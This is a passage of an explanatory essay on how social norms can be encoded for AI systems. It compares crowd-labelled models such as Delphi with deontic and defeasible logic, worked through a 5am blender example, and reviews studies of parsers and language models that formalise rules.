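Participants received no arguments, so these changes came from the numbers alone. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the revised judgments were better, and they warn against treating popularity or certainty as a sign of moral correctness. The study also does not show how often everyday norms divide people, because the researchers deliberately oversampled close votes. In 105 of the 135 dilemmas, the minority had at least 30% of the vote.

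### Whether a crowd's verdict is a moral verdict

Some critics think keeping the votes isn't enough. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) reject computing moral verdicts from crowd judgments at all, using Delphi as their example. They argue that when a model answers "it's wrong" about a new case, that answer is a claim about what ought to be, even if the training data only describe what some people think.

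They also object to averaging. In a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, the average of many guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. The guesses could be checked by weighing the ox, but moral questions have no comparable measurement. A majority may be prejudiced, as majorities in parts of Europe are against Roma people. Moral views improve when people dissent and argue, and Talat and colleagues think a model built from existing judgments leaves no room for this. They call the result "populism without democracy". The crowd workers neither control nor know about the verdicts a program derives from their answers, so it is unclear who is accountable for those verdicts.

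A narrower complaint is that the labels present health advice and religious rules as moral judgments. Delphi's output was "bad" for drinking soy milk if one is allergic to soy, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if one is Mormon.

Jiang and colleagues answer most of this in their 2025 article. They say that the Norm Bank records particular people's judgments, which the researchers don't necessarily endorse, and that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on everyday decisions. To defend starting from the crowd, they cite the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect people's judgments on many cases and look for the patterns behind them. If researchers wrote the principles themselves, their own values would carry more weight.

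The Delphi team accepts that crowds can be prejudiced. When they tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that a given group has a given human right, it disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often for poor, homeless and other disadvantaged people. Rawls later held that principles must also correct judgments, so the team built a version of Delphi that combines its predictions with ten moral rules. This version did better on difficult, morally charged cases and slightly worse on ordinary ones. To defend mixing different kinds of judgment, the team cites psychologists who see no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. That is a fair reason to include the blender norm, but it doesn't justify including a soy allergy.

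The reply works better for the data than for the program. "Most of these workers called it rude" is a report, but "It's rude" reads as advice when someone has asked the program whether to run the blender. According to Carnegie Council, the Delphi website added a disclaimer within days of its launch, after visitors got racist and pro-genocidal answers from it.

An answer that gave the vote and described the voters would be more honest, and a user could dispute it as a report about those people. It would still influence users, though, since participants in the 2026 experiment changed their minds after seeing only a count. It also wouldn't settle who is responsible when someone acts on the answer.

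Talat and colleagues would prefer machines with specific safety features, such as seat belts, to machines that make moral judgments. Some uses of Delphi are closer to a safety feature. Jiang and colleagues used it to choose among candidate sentences for a story-writing model, and human raters found the resulting stories more considerate, with no loss in writing quality. Delphi isn't used for advice in this case, but its labels still determine which sentences readers see.

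## The case for formal deontic rules

A formula such as F(blend | early and others asleep) states the condition under which blending is forbidden, whereas a user of Delphi has to infer that condition from its answers.

Logicians favour formulas because each one has a stated meaning, its consequences follow by fixed rules, and a person can inspect every step. Many researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to give computer programs moral competence, agree. Olson's doctoral thesis in computer science, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Northwestern University, 2025), distinguishes explainability from inspectability. A system is explainable to the extent that it can give readable justifications for its output, and inspectable to the extent that people can trace how it actually produced that output. Delphi's "it's rude" is a readable justification, but it doesn't show how the model arrived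 at the label. In a logical derivation, the steps that justify the output are also the steps that produced it.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic, which goes back to von Wright's work in the 1950s, defines obligation in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a way things might be, and Olson treats it simply as a set of statements that are true together. Some worlds are acceptable and others are not. The three operators then have exact definitions:

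- O(b) is true if b is true in every acceptable world.
- P(b) is true if b is true in at least one acceptable world.
- F(b) is true if b is true in no acceptable world.

Suppose a resident has promised to make a flatmate a smoothie at noon, when the noise bothers nobody. The resident blends in world w1 but not in world w2. Only w1 is acceptable, because the resident keeps the promise only there. The resident blends in every acceptable world, so O(b), "the resident ought to blend", is true. It is true even if w2 is the actual world, so a resident who doesn't blend still has the duty to do so.

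At 5am, with thin walls and no promise, only w2, the world without blending, is acceptable, so blending is forbidden. On a Saturday afternoon with no promise, both worlds are acceptable, so blending is optional.

| Acceptable worlds | O(b) | P(b) | F(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 only (blending) | True | True | False |
| w2 only (no blending) | False | False | True |
| Both | False | True | False |
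| Neither | True | False | True |

The last row is strange. If there are no acceptable worlds, then b is true in "every" one of them, since there is no counterexample, and so is its opposite. Blending would be both obligatory and forbidden, and nothing would be permitted. Standard deontic logic excludes this case. In the definition that Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) give in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, every world must have at least one ideal alternative. With that requirement, P(b) follows from O(b):

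1. Assume that O(b) is true.
2. Then b is true in every acceptable world, by the definition of O.
3. At least one world is acceptable, by the requirement. Call it v.
4. So b is true in v, from steps 2 and 3.
5. So P(b) is true, by the definition of P.

A reader who dislikes the conclusion can look for a step to reject, most naturally step 3, which amounts to assuming that a person can always do everything they ought to do. The resident who owes a flatmate a smoothie at 5am and owes the neighbours silence would deny that, and standard deontic logic cannot describe this resident's position without contradiction. This is a real limitation of the system, but the derivation shows exactly which assumption causes it.

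A general-purpose logic doesn't include the step from "obliged" to "permitted". Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, give the example of someone who is obliged to submit an assignment. Surely that person is also permitted to submit it, but in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", this doesn't follow without an extra axiom. Standard deontic logic, which they call KD, includes the step. When they paired language models with a theorem prover, the models produced more valid explanations overall in KD than in first-order logic, although first-order logic did better on commonsense problems.

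The definitions also let a short list of formulas cover many acts that nobody listed. Suppose F(blend) is true, so no acceptable world contains blending. Any world that contains blending at top speed contains blending, so blending at top speed is forbidden too. A prohibition on a general act therefore covers its more specific forms. An obligation to do a specific act implies an obligation to do the more general one. As Olson points out, if you must cook vegetables in the kitchen, it follows that you must cook in the kitchen. It doesn't follow that you must cook peppers, because you could cook carrots instead.

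A designer who uses formulas can prove that a system will treat "blending" and "blending at top speed" alike. A model trained on labels may well do the same, but its designer can't guarantee it. Olson considers such guarantees the main advantage of building a system on written norms.

However, the definitions fix the meaning of "obligatory" only after somebody has sorted the worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so the guarantee depends on a judgment made outside the logic. Two residents can accept every definition above and still disagree about whether the world with the 5am smoothie is acceptable.

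Another limitation, according to Pigozzi and van der Torre, is that standard deontic logic represents the obligations that hold in a situation but not the norms that produce them. A program that stores O(quiet) doesn't record whether the duty comes from the landlord's notice, a promise or the residents' expectations, so it can't determine whether the duty should end if the landlord takes the notice down. Pigozzi and van der Torre therefore think the logic should be built around norms instead of ideal worlds.

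### Conditional norms and detachment

F(blend) is too broad for the blender norm, which applies only at certain hours. Olson reports that many logicians now work with conditional norms, written O(b | c) and read as "b is obligatory given c", largely because of paradoxes in the standard system. An unconditional norm is a special case, O(b | ⊤), where ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true.

One way to define O(b | c) is to rank the worlds from ideal to morally worst, instead of sorting them into two groups. Farjami and colleagues include a logic of this type. O(b | c) is true if b holds in the best of the worlds where c holds. Suppose the best world at 5am is silent, the next best has a blender running behind a closed kitchen door, and the worst has one running with the door open. Blending is forbidden, because the best world contains none. But among the worlds with blending, the best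 is the one with the closed door, so O(close the door | blend) is also true. A resident who has decided to break the first norm can still follow the second. With only two groups, both blending worlds would be equally unacceptable, whether the door was open or closed.

To decide what to do, a person or program has to get from a conditional norm to an unconditional duty. Logicians call this step detachment, and they disagree about what it requires:

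- Factual detachment: from c and O(b | c), infer O(b).
- Deontic detachment: from O(c) and O(b | c), infer O(b).

Factual detachment derives a duty from a conditional norm when the condition is true, while deontic detachment derives it when the condition is itself obligatory. Consider the norm O(close the door | blend) again, and suppose that a promise to the flatmate makes blending obligatory. If the resident makes the smoothie, both rules yield a duty to close the door. If the resident breaks the promise and goes back to bed, only deontic detachment yields the duty, so the resident ought to get up and close the door even though nothing is blending. Without the promise, a resident who blends has the duty only under factual detachment.

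Olson chooses factual detachment because he thinks it fits people's intuitions and some findings in psychology. In one experiment, seeing a picture of a library and having the goal of visiting it made people think of being silent. In another, people littered more in places that already had litter. Nobody was obliged to visit the library or to have litter around them; these were facts of the situation. The experiments are about what prompts people to think of a norm or ignore one, so they give only modest support to a rule of inference. The blender norm provides a simpler reason. Its condition includes the hour, and nobody can have a duty to make it 5am, so only factual detachment can derive a duty from that norm.

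Conditional norms of this sort have no natural place for exceptions. Olson counts a norm as active in any situation that includes its condition. A ban on yelling in the library is therefore still active if the visitor is wearing clothes, which is sensible. But F(blend | early) is also still active on an early morning when the resident lives alone in a farmhouse or the house is on fire. The writer can extend the condition to "early, and others asleep, and no fire", but then has to think of every exception in advance. A program would also have to establish every part of the condition, including the absence of a fire, before it could apply the norm.

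### Defeasible rules and the 5am blender

A defeasible rule is one whose conclusion holds unless something defeats it. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use a logic of such rules to represent consumer protection rules for Australian telephone companies. Each rule has the form

r: a1, …, an ⇒ c

where r is the rule's name, a1 to an are its premises and c is its conclusion. The conclusion can contain O, F or P. A separate list, the superiority relation, records which rule prevails when two rules with conflicting conclusions both apply.

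The blender norm and one exception to it need two rules and one entry in that list:

r1: early ⇒ F(blend)

r2: early, alone ⇒ P(blend)

r2 > r1

Here "alone" means that nobody else is within earshot. To prove a conclusion, a program first needs a rule that supports it and whose premises all hold. Then, for each rule that supports the opposite conclusion, the program must either show that the rule does not apply or defeat it with an applicable rule that ranks higher.

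Suppose the only fact on record is that it is early.

1. r1 supports F(blend), and its one premise holds, so r1 applies.
2. r2 is the only rule for the opposite conclusion. It needs "alone", which is not on record, so the program discards it.
3. No opposing rule is left, so the verdict is F(blend).

Now add the fact "alone".

1. r1 still applies, but so does r2, and the program can no longer discard it.
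2. No rule for F(blend) ranks above r2, so the proof of F(blend) fails.
3. r2 supports P(blend). The opposing rule, r1, applies, but r2 ranks above it and defeats it.
4. The verdict is P(blend).

One extra fact has reversed the verdict without any change to the rules. This cannot happen in classical logic, where a new premise can add conclusions but never remove them. People often reason defeasibly, as when they call early blending rude and then take it back when they hear about the farmhouse.

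| Facts on record | Rules that apply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Early | r1 | Forbidden |
| Early, alone | r1 and r2, and r2 prevails | Permitted |
| Alone, at noon | None | None |
| Early, alone, but with no ranking | r1 and r2, and neither prevails | None |

In von Wright's terms, the permission in the second row is strong, while the one at noon is only weak. In the last row, each rule blocks the other, so the program returns no verdict. This is safer than a contradiction, but the designer still has to decide what the program should do next.

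The program discards r2 in the first case because nobody has established that the resident is alone, which is different from establishing that there are neighbours. A program with no information about who is nearby will therefore treat early blending as forbidden. That default seems right, because a mistake would delay a smoothie rather than keep a neighbour awake. A designer who disagrees can add "others asleep" to the premises of r1, so that the rule forbids early blending only when someone has established that others are asleep.

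The telephone rules work the same way. A company must not close a customer's complaint unless the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. Horner and colleagues report that when a language model tried to formalise this rule, it wrote the absence of every exception into the premises of the prohibition. They judged this unnecessary. The prohibition needs only the premise that there is a complaint, because the separate rules permitting closure already cover the exceptions. So if the regulator adds another exception, a coder can add a rule for it and rank that rule without rewriting the old ones.

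Other defeasible logics put the exception inside the rule. Olson combines one of these, Raymond Reiter's default logic, with deontic logic to interpret people's changing instructions. In default logic, one can infer that a bird flies unless the known facts imply that it is a penguin. A blender rule in that style would forbid early blending unless the known facts imply that nobody is in earshot. Such a rule is compact when it has one exception, but it gets harder to maintain as more are added.

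In both styles, people who disagree with a verdict can find out what they disagree about. One neighbour may think "alone" is false when there is a baby in the next flat, while another may accept that it is true but object to r2. Delphi gave different answers about killing bears but no second rule or ranking that anyone could examine.

### Olson's argument for explicit norms

Olson argues, more ambitiously, that a machine that takes all its norms from other people's judgments does not know those norms, even when they are correct. He calls methods that get norms this way bottom-up; Delphi is one example. Top-down methods start from written norms and rules of inference.

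The argument depends on a story by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard about Gullible Joe, who believes whatever anyone tells him. As a joke, Joe's friends tell him that the moon is made of cheese, and it turns out that it is. Joe's belief is true only by luck, because he would have believed the same thing if the moon had been rock. A scientist who examined the moon with instruments knows that it is cheese, because she would have got a different answer if it had been rock.

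Olson thinks that a bottom-up system is in Joe's position. Suppose its trainers correctly label harming people as wrong. They could easily have been trolls, or joking, or so tired that they chose the wrong label, and the system would then have learned by the same method that harming people is fine. His real-life example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. It became racist and misogynistic, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

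A machine with sensors can check the factual claims people tell it, but no sensor detects moral wrongness. According to Olson, only a more basic norm can support a norm, so the chain has to end in a few moral axioms that people write in by hand. For example, from F(harm) and the fact that drunk driving harms people, a program can derive F(drunk driving), whatever its trainers say about it. In a video game where nobody gets hurt, the factual premise is false, so the conclusion no longer follows.

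Olson tested this idea on 109 norms taken from psychological studies of how people distinguish moral rules from conventions. He classed 34 as moral and 75 as conventional. In one condition he reversed all the judgments, so that the system learned from people who said you should hit others and eat with your fingers. One version of the system had seven axioms, including a duty to help and prohibitions on harm, lying and unfairness, and the other version had none.

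| After learning from reversed judgments | Moral norms it got right | Odd conventions it adopted |
|---|---|---|
| With axioms | 28 of 34 | 74 of 75 |
| Without axioms | 0 of 34 | 75 of 75 |

The axioms blocked nearly all the bad moral advice while still letting the system learn local manners. The only convention it rejected was talking back to a teacher, which it had classified as harm. Its six moral failures can be explained more precisely than a neural network's errors usually can. All six involved the duty to help. Obligations pass only from specific acts to general ones, so "you must help an injured person" does not follow from "you must help". Prohibitions pass from general acts to specific ones, and they succeeded in all 27 cases.

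The test favored the axioms, though. Olson wrote them himself, added 120 facts and 20 rules to the system's background knowledge, and sided with the axioms where the original studies disagreed about whether a norm was moral. The version without axioms was designed to accept what people told it, so it was almost certain to score zero. The result shows that axioms can filter out bad testimony, but not how a model like Delphi or a current language model would respond to the same treatment.

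Olson raises a serious objection to his own case. The axioms are written by people, so a system that trusts those people may depend on luck to be right, just as much as one that trusts its trainers. He replies that a very small and abstract set of axioms depends less on the outlook of one society and is more likely to be right, but he isn't sure that this fully answers the objection. He also grants that a plain ban on harm would forbid a surgeon to operate on a willing patient. He suggests that perhaps the formulas should produce reasons for and against an act and leave the final judgment to a human.

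The argument also assumes that some moral norms are true whatever anyone believes. That may be right for "do not harm people", but it fits the blender norm poorly. Whether running a blender at 5am is rude depends on what people in the building expect, so their testimony is the right evidence. If all the residents changed their minds, the norm would change too, and a system that changed its answer would be right. Olson's design allows for this because it adopts conventions from what people say unless an axiom rules them out. His argument therefore supports adding a few written prohibitions to a large body of learned manners, much like the version of Delphi with ten added moral rules, but it doesn't support writing every social norm as a formula.

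### The cost of writing rules by hand

Olson concedes that top-down systems tend to be rigid and rarely scale enough to be deployed. A bottom-up system can keep learning new norms and exceptions from new examples. The two-rule blender program can handle the farmhouse only because someone wrote r2, and it would still forbid using the blender to wake people in a burning house.

Adding the missing rules takes experts, and the work is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced coder can formalise only four or five pages of law a day, and that burnout is a serious concern. They also mention a more recent experiment that found a similar rate.

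The blender sentence shows why the work is slow. The coder has to add the sleepers, choose an operator for "rude", and decide whether "5am" means that minute or any time before people get up. Then the coder has to look for other rules that could conflict with the new one and decide which rule in each pair takes priority. The symbols also have to match across the collection. If one rule uses "alone" and another uses "nobody_nearby", a program will treat them as unrelated until someone connects them.

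Experts formalise the same text in different ways. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders separately formalised the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Even when the researchers counted rules with the same meaning as matches, the coders agreed on about 3% of the rules. After the coders settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. A project that needs one consistent set of rules therefore has to include time for these discussions as well as the coding.

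The rules also need background knowledge. A program can't apply a ban on disturbing sleepers to a blender unless it has the facts that blenders are loud and that loud noises wake people. The knowledge base Olson used already contained nearly a million facts, but he still had to add 140 facts and rules to test 109 norms.

The 292,000 rules of thumb that Forbes and colleagues collected would fill about 5,800 pages at 500 words a page. One coder working through four or five pages a day would need five or six years. That estimate is probably too low, because a statute reuses the same terms, while the rules of thumb cover subjects as different as blenders, weddings and stolen money, and each new subject needs new symbols and new facts.

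Olson adds that relying on experts makes the result biased as well as expensive. Crowd workers wrote the rules of thumb after some training, but few people could write r1 and r2, and fewer could check a thousand such rules for conflicts. A formal system therefore contains the norms that its coders know about and think worth formalising. This is one reason Olson wants machines to learn norms from ordinary sentences, and Horner and colleagues are trying to have language models do this work.

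## What is lost when a norm is converted from one form to another

One way to test how much of a norm a form preserves is to convert the norm into it and back, then compare the two versions. For example, "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" might become F(blend | early and others asleep), which a reader could turn back into "It is forbidden to run a blender early in the morning while other people are asleep". The new sentence keeps the act but replaces "rude" with "forbidden" and "5am" with "early in the morning". If the converted form is only the label "bad", a reader cannot tell from it that the norm was about blenders.

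### From a sentence to a label

Suppose a dataset pairs the situation "my roommate ran the blender at 5am" with the rule "it's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping". Replacing the rule with the label "bad" removes the act (making loud noises), the condition (while others are sleeping) and the kind of fault (rudeness). A program can't tell from the label whether the problem was the noise or, for example, borrowing the blender without asking. It also can't tell whether running the blender at noon would be fine.

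A coarser list of labels preserves less of the meaning of "rude". Forbes and colleagues used a five-point scale on which "bad" covers anything frowned upon, rude or unkind, such as littering or saying something mean to a friend. Making a smoothie early in the morning, dropping a wrapper and making a hurtful remark all get the same label, though only the hurtful remark clearly calls for an apology.

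Adding more labels helps only partly, because many rules still share the same combination. Forbes and colleagues also recorded expected agreement (five levels), legality (three) and cultural pressure (five). Together with the five levels of social judgment, these allow 375 combinations, so the corpus's 260,000 distinct rules would average nearly 700 per combination. Workers could also mark any of five moral foundations, which are broad kinds of moral concern such as care and loyalty. Including these gives 12,000 combinations with an average of about 22 rules each, so a reader still could not recover a particular rule from its labels.

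Labels can also add information. The blender sentence doesn't mention legality, so workers had to supply it from their own knowledge. The moral foundations sometimes separate faults that a single thick word, such as "rude", covers. The annotation guide classifies one example of rudeness, a cheerleader who boos her own team, under loyalty and another, an employee who walks away while the boss is talking, under authority.

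### From a sentence to a formula

Some rules of thumb have no obvious deontic formula. The guidelines for workers approve "It's devastating to be excluded from a wedding you were invited to" as a rule for someone who wants to withdraw a friend's invitation. The operators O, F and P apply to acts that a person can do or refrain from, but being excluded is something that happens to the guest. "Devastating" is also not a judgment of anyone's conduct.

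A coder could formalize the rule by addressing it to the host, as F(exclude | invited), which is a clear norm but a different one. According to another rule in the corpus, for a similar situation, it is reasonable to rescind a wedding invitation if someone is no longer your friend. A reader can accept both this rule and the original, because a reasonable decision can still devastate someone. The two conflict only because the coder has rewritten the original as a prohibition on the host.

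Forbes and colleagues had workers label each action as something a person does or something a person experiences. Feeling upset when someone calls you a name is an experience, while being mad about it for two days counts as something you do. A program could use this label to keep experiences out of a set of formal rules. The rules would then omit how exclusion feels, which is a large part of why a host should hesitate to exclude someone.

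Praise is also hard to express in deontic rules. One example of a "very good" act is buying groceries for a neighbour who is short of money. O would make this a duty, and P would treat it the same as reading before bed. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning good beyond what duty requires, and standard deontic logic has no operator for them.

A formula can also commit a speaker to more than she meant. Suppose a patient called Karli tells a care robot not to share her medical records. Her prescriptions are part of her records, so the formula implies that the robot must not tell her mother what she is taking. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, treat this conclusion as an estimate of what Karli believes. She may be happy for her mother to know but not have mentioned the exception. A human listener might make the same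 guess, but could also ask Karli whether she meant to include her mother.

### Degrees of strength

Talking on the phone in a train and pushing another passenger to the ground both break norms, and the deontic operator F ("forbidden") marks both the same way. Bertram Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020) tested whether English speakers share a finer scale. In the first of four online studies, participants ranked 23 terms by strength, either from "perfectly okay" up to the strongest prohibition or from "optional" up to the strongest prescription. The average correlation between one person's order and the group's was 0.76 for prohibitions and 0.60 for prescriptions, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the terms are more than loose synonyms. In the second study, a new group rated terms from 1 to 10, and the average ratings almost exactly matched the earlier ranks,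 with a correlation of 0.98.

For the last study, Malle analysed answers from 190 people, who imagined someone teaching them the norms of a new community. They ranked eight terms and then rated each from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"). From these he chose five prohibitions and five prescriptions that people clearly distinguished from one another.

| Prohibition | Mean strength | Prescription | Mean strength |
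|---|---|---|---|
| Frowned upon | 4.25 | Suggested | 5.36 |
| Objectionable | 5.89 | Encouraged | 6.31 |
| Unacceptable | 7.31 | Called for | 7.31 |
| Barred | 9.47 | Expected | 8.87 |
| Forbidden | 10.58 | Required | 10.30 |

F is usually read as "forbidden", the strongest of the prohibitions. "Rude" was not one of the terms, but Forbes and colleagues group it with "frowned upon", the weakest. If that grouping is roughly right, writing the blender norm with F changes it from the weakest prohibition to the strongest.

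These ratings are of words without acts attached. Malle leaves open whether an "unacceptable" harm is always worse than an "objectionable" one. He concludes that formal models need either far more operators or a number for the strength of each norm.

It is easier to attach a number than to reason with it. Malle doesn't know whether the steps on the scale are equal, so a program can't add the numbers for two frowned-upon acts and conclude that they outweigh one unacceptable act. The superiority relation in defeasible logic doesn't provide degrees. In the farmhouse case, the permission to blend prevails because it fits the circumstances better, which doesn't show how serious early blending is elsewhere.

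### Olson's parser

Olson built a parser so that people could teach norms to a program in English. It converts each sentence into a norm frame, a record with slots for the context, the behaviour and the evaluation. For "You should not eat in the library", it works roughly as follows:

1. A language-understanding program lists possible meanings for each word. "Eat" could mean eating in general or having a meal.
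2. Scores that Olson set by hand favour one meaning. Having a meal scores 20 and eating in general scores 1.
3. Hand-written rules, about fifty in all, look for a word such as "should", a behaviour, and a place or time.
4. The parser fills the slots. The context is being in a library, the behaviour is having a meal, and the evaluation is "impermissible".

Human readers know that the rule covers biscuits. Whether the frame does depends on how the program's knowledge base defines a meal.

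The evaluation comes from a short table:

| Words in the sentence | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| Ought to, should, must | Obligatory |
| Ought not, should not, must not, cannot, do not | Impermissible |
| Can, may | Optional |
| A bare command, such as "Wear shoes in public" | Obligatory |

"Should" and "must" end up the same, although Malle lists them among the ways a teacher signals how strong a norm is. "May" gains meaning when it becomes "optional", which also rules out an obligation. Olson reasons that speakers ought to be as specific as they can, so someone who thought the act obligatory would have used a stronger word. That inference is usually right, but a speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as when a parent tells a child, "You may leave the table, and in fact you must."

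The table does not cover "It is rude to", so someone would have to reword the blender norm as "You should not run a blender at 5am" before parsing it. This would remove the word "rude", and no measure of the parser's accuracy would count the loss.

Olson tested the parser on 50 norm sentences from etiquette books and websites, and on 55 non-norm sentences he wrote to resemble them, such as "Karli yelled in the library". The parser recognised 48 of the 50 norms and rejected 53 of the 55 other sentences. For example, it missed "You can play songs at concerts" and classified "Jack was reading on the airplane" as a norm. Olson checked the 48 frames himself and judged all of them correct.

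Olson calls the 105 sentences a training dataset, and his evaluation doesn't test the parser on unseen sentences. A hand-written parser doesn't learn from examples, but its author can keep adding rules until the examples work. Olson and colleagues later tested a dialogue agent, SocialBot, on a synthetic dataset. That experiment tests whether the agent respects changing privacy norms, so it doesn't show how much ordinary English the parser can handle. The 48 correct frames show that the conversion can work for short sentences built around words like "should". Olson says that the sentences were quite constrained, and that the parser would turn "Karli should not eat in the library" into a rule for everyone.

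### Language models and legal text

Horner and colleagues gave the same kind of task to eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. The models had to turn 22 passages of the Australian telephone code that deal with complaints into defeasible deontic rules. The prompt contained step-by-step instructions and three worked examples.

The researchers asked whether a model's rules covered the whole passage. They then checked each rule for valid syntax, correct meaning, the right operator, suitable premises, and sensible, consistent names. These five checks ran in order, and a rule that failed one automatically failed the rest. The score for a passage was:

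score = m × average over its rules of (checks passed ÷ 5)

Here m is 1 if the rules cover the whole passage and 0.5 if they leave something out. Suppose a model writes two rules, one perfect and one with the wrong premises. The perfect rule scores 1, and the other passes three checks and scores 0.6. The passage then scores 0.8, or 0.4 if the rules leave something out. A score of 0.6 is high for a rule that applies in the wrong cases. The researchers also reported a stricter score that counted only perfect passages.

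They also compared the models' output with 52 rules written by experts:

| Model | Rules written | Conclusion matches an expert rule | Premises match as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57 | 44 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 51 | 39 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 42 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 42 | 32 |

In this comparison, the models never confused obligations, permissions and prohibitions with one another. They made more mistakes with the conditions. For example, o3 reached the right conclusion for 44 of the 52 expert rules, but got both the conclusion and the premises right for only 36 (69%). Further training on 44 other passages raised GPT-4o's number of rules with both parts right from 32 to 36, and no other method tested exceeded 36.

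The models also used names inconsistently, and a program needs consistent names to connect one rule with another. The experts always wrote "resolvable15Days", but models wrote "resolveIn15Days" in one passage and "resolvedBy15Days" in another. When given a list of names already in use, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places. One rule let a company close a complaint if the company had complied with another clause, but no other rule used that clause's name, so the permission could never take effect.

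The comparison with the experts is somewhat unfair to the models. If a model split one expert rule into three correct ones, only one could count as a match. The models also lost marks for formalising parts of the text that the experts had left out. But the study omits the superiority relation, because these passages seldom needed it, so it doesn't test whether a model can work out which of two conflicting rules should prevail. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

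A telephone code is easier to formalise than everyday manners in some ways. It names the party it binds (the supplier), uses "must", and states most of its conditions, which probably helps explain why there were no errors with operators. The blender sentence has no "must" and names neither the person it binds nor the people sleeping. But articles in the code can run to four or five pages and refer to one another, while rules of thumb average ten words and stand alone. A model formalising rules of thumb would probably make fewer mistakes with cross-references and more with operators and unstated conditions.

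### Forms with slots

Some researchers use forms that lie between English and logic and divide a norm into named parts. The blender norm could look like this in three of them:

| Form | The blender norm |
|---|---|
| Norm frame | Context: early, others asleep. Behaviour: running a blender. Evaluation: impermissible. |
| SLEEC rule | If the user asks for a smoothie then the robot makes one, unless it is early and others are asleep, in which case the robot waits and explains why. |
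| Grammar of institutions | Attributes: residents. Deontic: must not. Aim: run a blender. Conditions: early, when others are asleep. Or else: none. |

A program stores each norm frame among the beliefs of a particular person or group, so it records whose norm it is. All three basic versions of the blender norm leave this out. Frames also make duplicates easier to spot. The program described in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) checks for an existing frame with the same context and behaviour before it adds a new one, so two wordings of one norm can become one record. A designer can also add slots, perhaps one for the kind of fault, which would keep the word "rude".

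A norm stored in slots can still be recorded incorrectly. In one of Olson's examples, Karli says, "Do not cook peppers with a plastic spatula", and the program stores a frame with an empty context. Later she adds that she is okay with it if her son is asleep. Olson puts "her son is asleep" in the context slot and reads the result as permission to cook. But the evaluation slot still contains "impermissible", so the frame as printed forbids the case that Karli allowed. The program needs to change the evaluation or store a second frame.

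Olson and colleagues simplify norm frames further when they use them for planning. Their agent consults the frames only to decide whether a plan already under consideration may go ahead, so they treat both "obligatory" and "optional" as permissions. "You must share my health conditions with my children" then has the same effect as "You may". This is good enough for a kitchen robot deciding whether to run the blender when asked, but the norm would never lead a care robot to tell the children without being asked, even when the robot ought to.

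SLEEC rules, named for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, follow a fixed English pattern that philosophers, lawyers and other experts can write. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, show how to compile them into ordinary logic. In their example, a nursing-home robot should open the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, it should refuse and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them after all. Let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. Let o be an obligation to open the curtains, n an obligation not to, and s an obligation to explain. With ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the rule becomes:

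a ∧ d → o

a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s

a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

Extra conditions on each line preserve the order of the exceptions. A person still has to notice that "tells" means "asks" when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, and "says to" when the robot tells the user why it won't.

"Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she misses it if she is in Rome. Troquard and colleagues leave this suggestion out of the formula, because a speaker can add that Ana may join remotely from Rome. Olson, in contrast, treats "may" as implying "not obligatory", which by the same test it should not.

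Translating norms into ordinary logic can hide conflicts between them. In standard deontic logic, an obligation to open the curtains contradicts an obligation to keep them closed. In the translation, o and n are unrelated letters, so a program could derive both from two different rules and find no contradiction, unless someone adds a formula that rules out the combination. Troquard and colleagues accept the simpler logic because it is enough for rules of this pattern and runs on widely available software.

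The choice of software can also change what the robot does. Troquard and colleagues also write the rule in Prolog, a logic-based programming language that treats missing facts as false. Suppose the user asks the robot to open the curtains, and the robot has no information about the user's clothes or mood. With the three formulas, the robot can derive neither an obligation to open the curtains nor an obligation to refuse. With the Prolog version, it refuses and says it can't open the curtains while the user is undressed, even though the user may be fully dressed.

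Crawford and Ostrom's grammar of institutions stays closer to the original text, because a coder can sort the words of a statement into slots without replacing them with symbols. Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues were the first to code real documents with it, using two pieces of US legislation. Laws usually contain a word such as "shall" or "may" for the deontic slot, but the blender sentence has no such word. The grammar classifies the sentence as a norm if the coder infers "must not" from "rude", but as a shared strategy if the coder records only explicit wording and leaves the slot empty. A shared strategy describes what people usually do, so the second coding wrongly implies that the residents usually run a blender at 5am.

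## Whether a rule of thumb says more than a platitude

"It's rude to be cheap" applies to tips, shared bills, wedding presents and rounds of drinks, but it settles none of these cases. Two people with opposing views on tipping a cashier can both accept it, because they disagree about whether leaving no tip counts as cheap. "Murder is wrong" has a different defect. It repeats a judgment we already make when we call a killing murder.

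If most rules of thumb were platitudes, a corpus of 292,000 of them would add little to a short list of virtues. A more useful rule describes conduct in words that people can apply before they judge whether the conduct is right or wrong. "It's rude to leave a waiter no tip" is such a rule, because anyone can check whether a customer left a tip.

### The corpus's safeguards

Forbes and colleagues asked their workers to balance specificity against vagueness. The guidelines illustrate this with a narrator who did not tip a cashier last Tuesday:

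| Rule of thumb | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude | Too specific: it repeats the situation and adds a judgment |
| It's rude to be cheap | Too vague: it is only distantly connected to the situation |
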